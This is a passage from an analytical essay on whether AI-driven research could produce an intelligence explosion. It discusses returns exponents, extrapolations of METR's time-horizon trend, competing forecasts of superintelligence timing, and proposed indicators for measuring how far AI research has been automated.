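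It also matters which tasks people measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with new data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam reports that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, but the comparison is a good reason not to treat METR's doubling time as the rate at which AI is becoming more useful in research.

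### What local returns can show

The blow-up condition depends on f at every level of capability, including levels that no system has reached. Suppose that p is 1.1 until A reaches 1,000 and 0.9 after that. Measurements taken before A reaches 1,000 would be identical to those of a process with an asymptote. Returns can also be weak for a long time and become much stronger later. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way.

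A rising growth rate isn't enough to show that capability is heading for a vertical asymptote. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the standard economic model would suggest an asymptote. But the pattern also fits A = e^(0.05t²), where A is capability and t is time in months, and this curve has no asymptote. A would still rise more than a thousandfold in the first year.

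A ceiling is just as hard to see in advance. In the usual model of growth that levels off, the growth rate is k(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, growth is only 1% slower than with no ceiling. Ord lists several possible ceilings well below the limits of intelligence itself, such as the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow.

He grants that returns above the threshold are still limited evidence for an explosion, and returns below it are limited evidence against one. This seems right, and the evidence is probably more useful than the negative result implies. The theorem is about infinity, while most people want to know whether AI will improve a hundredfold or a thousandfold within a few years. Strong returns would have to last only over that range, so measurements at nearby levels are relevant.

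However, knowing the exponent alone isn't enough to answer that question either. With p at 0.9 and k at 10 per year, A rises about a thousandfold in one year. With p at 1.1 and k at 1, the same rise takes five years. So someone could be right that returns are below the threshold and still be wrong to expect slow progress. This limitation applies to Naam's earlier estimate that the feedback from AI to AI research is too weak to sustain itself, just as the negative result applies to the economists' estimates above 1.

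### Superintelligence within a year

The day after METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She thought it reasonable to expect researchers to speed up more and more as AI improves. Mowshowitz made a similar but weaker claim that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He added that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit bottlenecks.

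To see how much depends on the word "compounds", suppose the pace took about a year to double. At least three continuations are possible:

- The pace stays at twice the old rate. The next year brings two years' worth of progress at the old rate.
- The pace doubles again over the next year, and again the year after. The next year brings about 2.9 years' worth.
- Each doubling of the pace takes half as long as the last. The next doublings take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the pace becomes infinite after twelve months.

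The third pattern would produce superintelligence within a year, unless something stopped it first. All three patterns fit a single observed doubling equally well, and the size of that doubling is uncertain. Mowshowitz, summarizing METR's report, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3. The doubling also may not mean that p is above 1. If efficiency grew exponentially before late 2025 and has grown exponentially at a higher rate since, then k has changed and p has stayed at 1. The roughly straight lines that nostalgebraist saw on either side of the break fit this reading, if equal steps on Anthropic's index represent equal percentage gains in efficiency.

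The time needed to produce each generation of models is another constraint. In the third pattern, the eighth further doubling of the pace would take less than two days. A laboratory that needs even a month to train and test a new model can't keep to that schedule, although it might get much of the way to superintelligence before falling behind. Ord's theorem therefore doesn't refute Cotra's forecast, which requires a large finite gain but not an asymptote.

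Davidson read the same findings and thought that progress after full automation could still either speed up or slow down. A shortage of chips for experiments might slow it down later. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case progress would slow down unless computing power kept growing. Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

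Cotra's own record is a reason not to dismiss fast forecasts. In January 2026 she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, somewhat above the long-run trend. By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had reached half that, and she concluded that she had been much too conservative. But being some months ahead of a trend is a much smaller departure than the third pattern, and the doubled pace on its own gives little support to a date within a year.

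### Measurements that would discriminate better

Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for the later stage in which models learn from checkable tasks. Public release dates are a poor substitute, because companies use models internally before releasing them. If the first generation takes six months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, all the generations together can never take more than five years, so singular growth is possible as long as the pattern lasts. After ten generations, the next would take about two months. If the times stopped falling there, that loop would not produce an asymptote, although growth could still be extremely fast.

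Repeated estimates of the returns exponent would also help, because a single average over the whole period would hide any change. Ord recommends looking at how the exponent changes as capability rises. If it fell from 1.3 to 1.1 over successive years, that would suggest that easy improvements were running out, even though it was still above the threshold.

Knowing how much progress comes from software alone would be even more useful. Davidson's central question is whether the loop can accelerate with computing power held fixed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a measure that comes close: the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If a benchmark score needs half as much computing power this year as last, efficiency has doubled. We would expect large and sustained increases in this rate if AI were speeding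 up the discovery of better algorithms.

Chan and colleagues describe weaknesses in the measure. Scoring 50% on a test could take less and less compute while the best possible score stayed at 75%. A company may have to train extra models to make the comparison. Efficiency gains can also depend on scale. One study they cite found that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Some of the apparent improvement in software may therefore come from using more chips, and a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would not get the same gains.

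This efficiency measure is one of 14 that Chan and colleagues propose. Many of the others are about whether people can still oversee the research, but several would show how far AI has taken it over:

| Indicator | Possible sign of automation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less time on research tasks, more on directing and checking AI | Time spent says little about the quality of the work |
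| Number of researchers | A smaller staff does the same work | People may become more valuable until automation is complete, so staff could grow |
| Use of computing power | A larger share goes to running AI inside the company | Companies need a system for classifying what each job is for |
| Computing power's share of research spending | Spending shifts from salaries to chips | Cheaper or dearer chips would also change the share |

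Chan and colleagues stress that these indicators work best in combination. Outsiders can already estimate staff numbers and computing use from public sources, and companies could report more sensitive figures to governments in confidence. But none of the indicators in the table measures returns. A company could automate nearly all its research while each new model helped no more than the last. To rule that out, someone would have to compare how well successive models make improvements from the same starting point and with the same budget, as researchers have done with small self-improving programs.

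These comparisons need tests that can still separate good systems from better ones, and such tests are getting harder to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update of November 20, reports both fast improvement and growing difficulty in measuring it. The older tests had too few long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long a person would need for them. The update therefore adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

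METR found that progress was still exponential on tasks with checkable answers, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results support the sceptics' view that skill at checkable tasks carries over only partly to the rest of research. They also show why progress is getting harder to measure. A program can mark a coding task in seconds, but METR's researchers had to read and judge each proposed test, and they would struggle to grade a model that designed better tests than they do.
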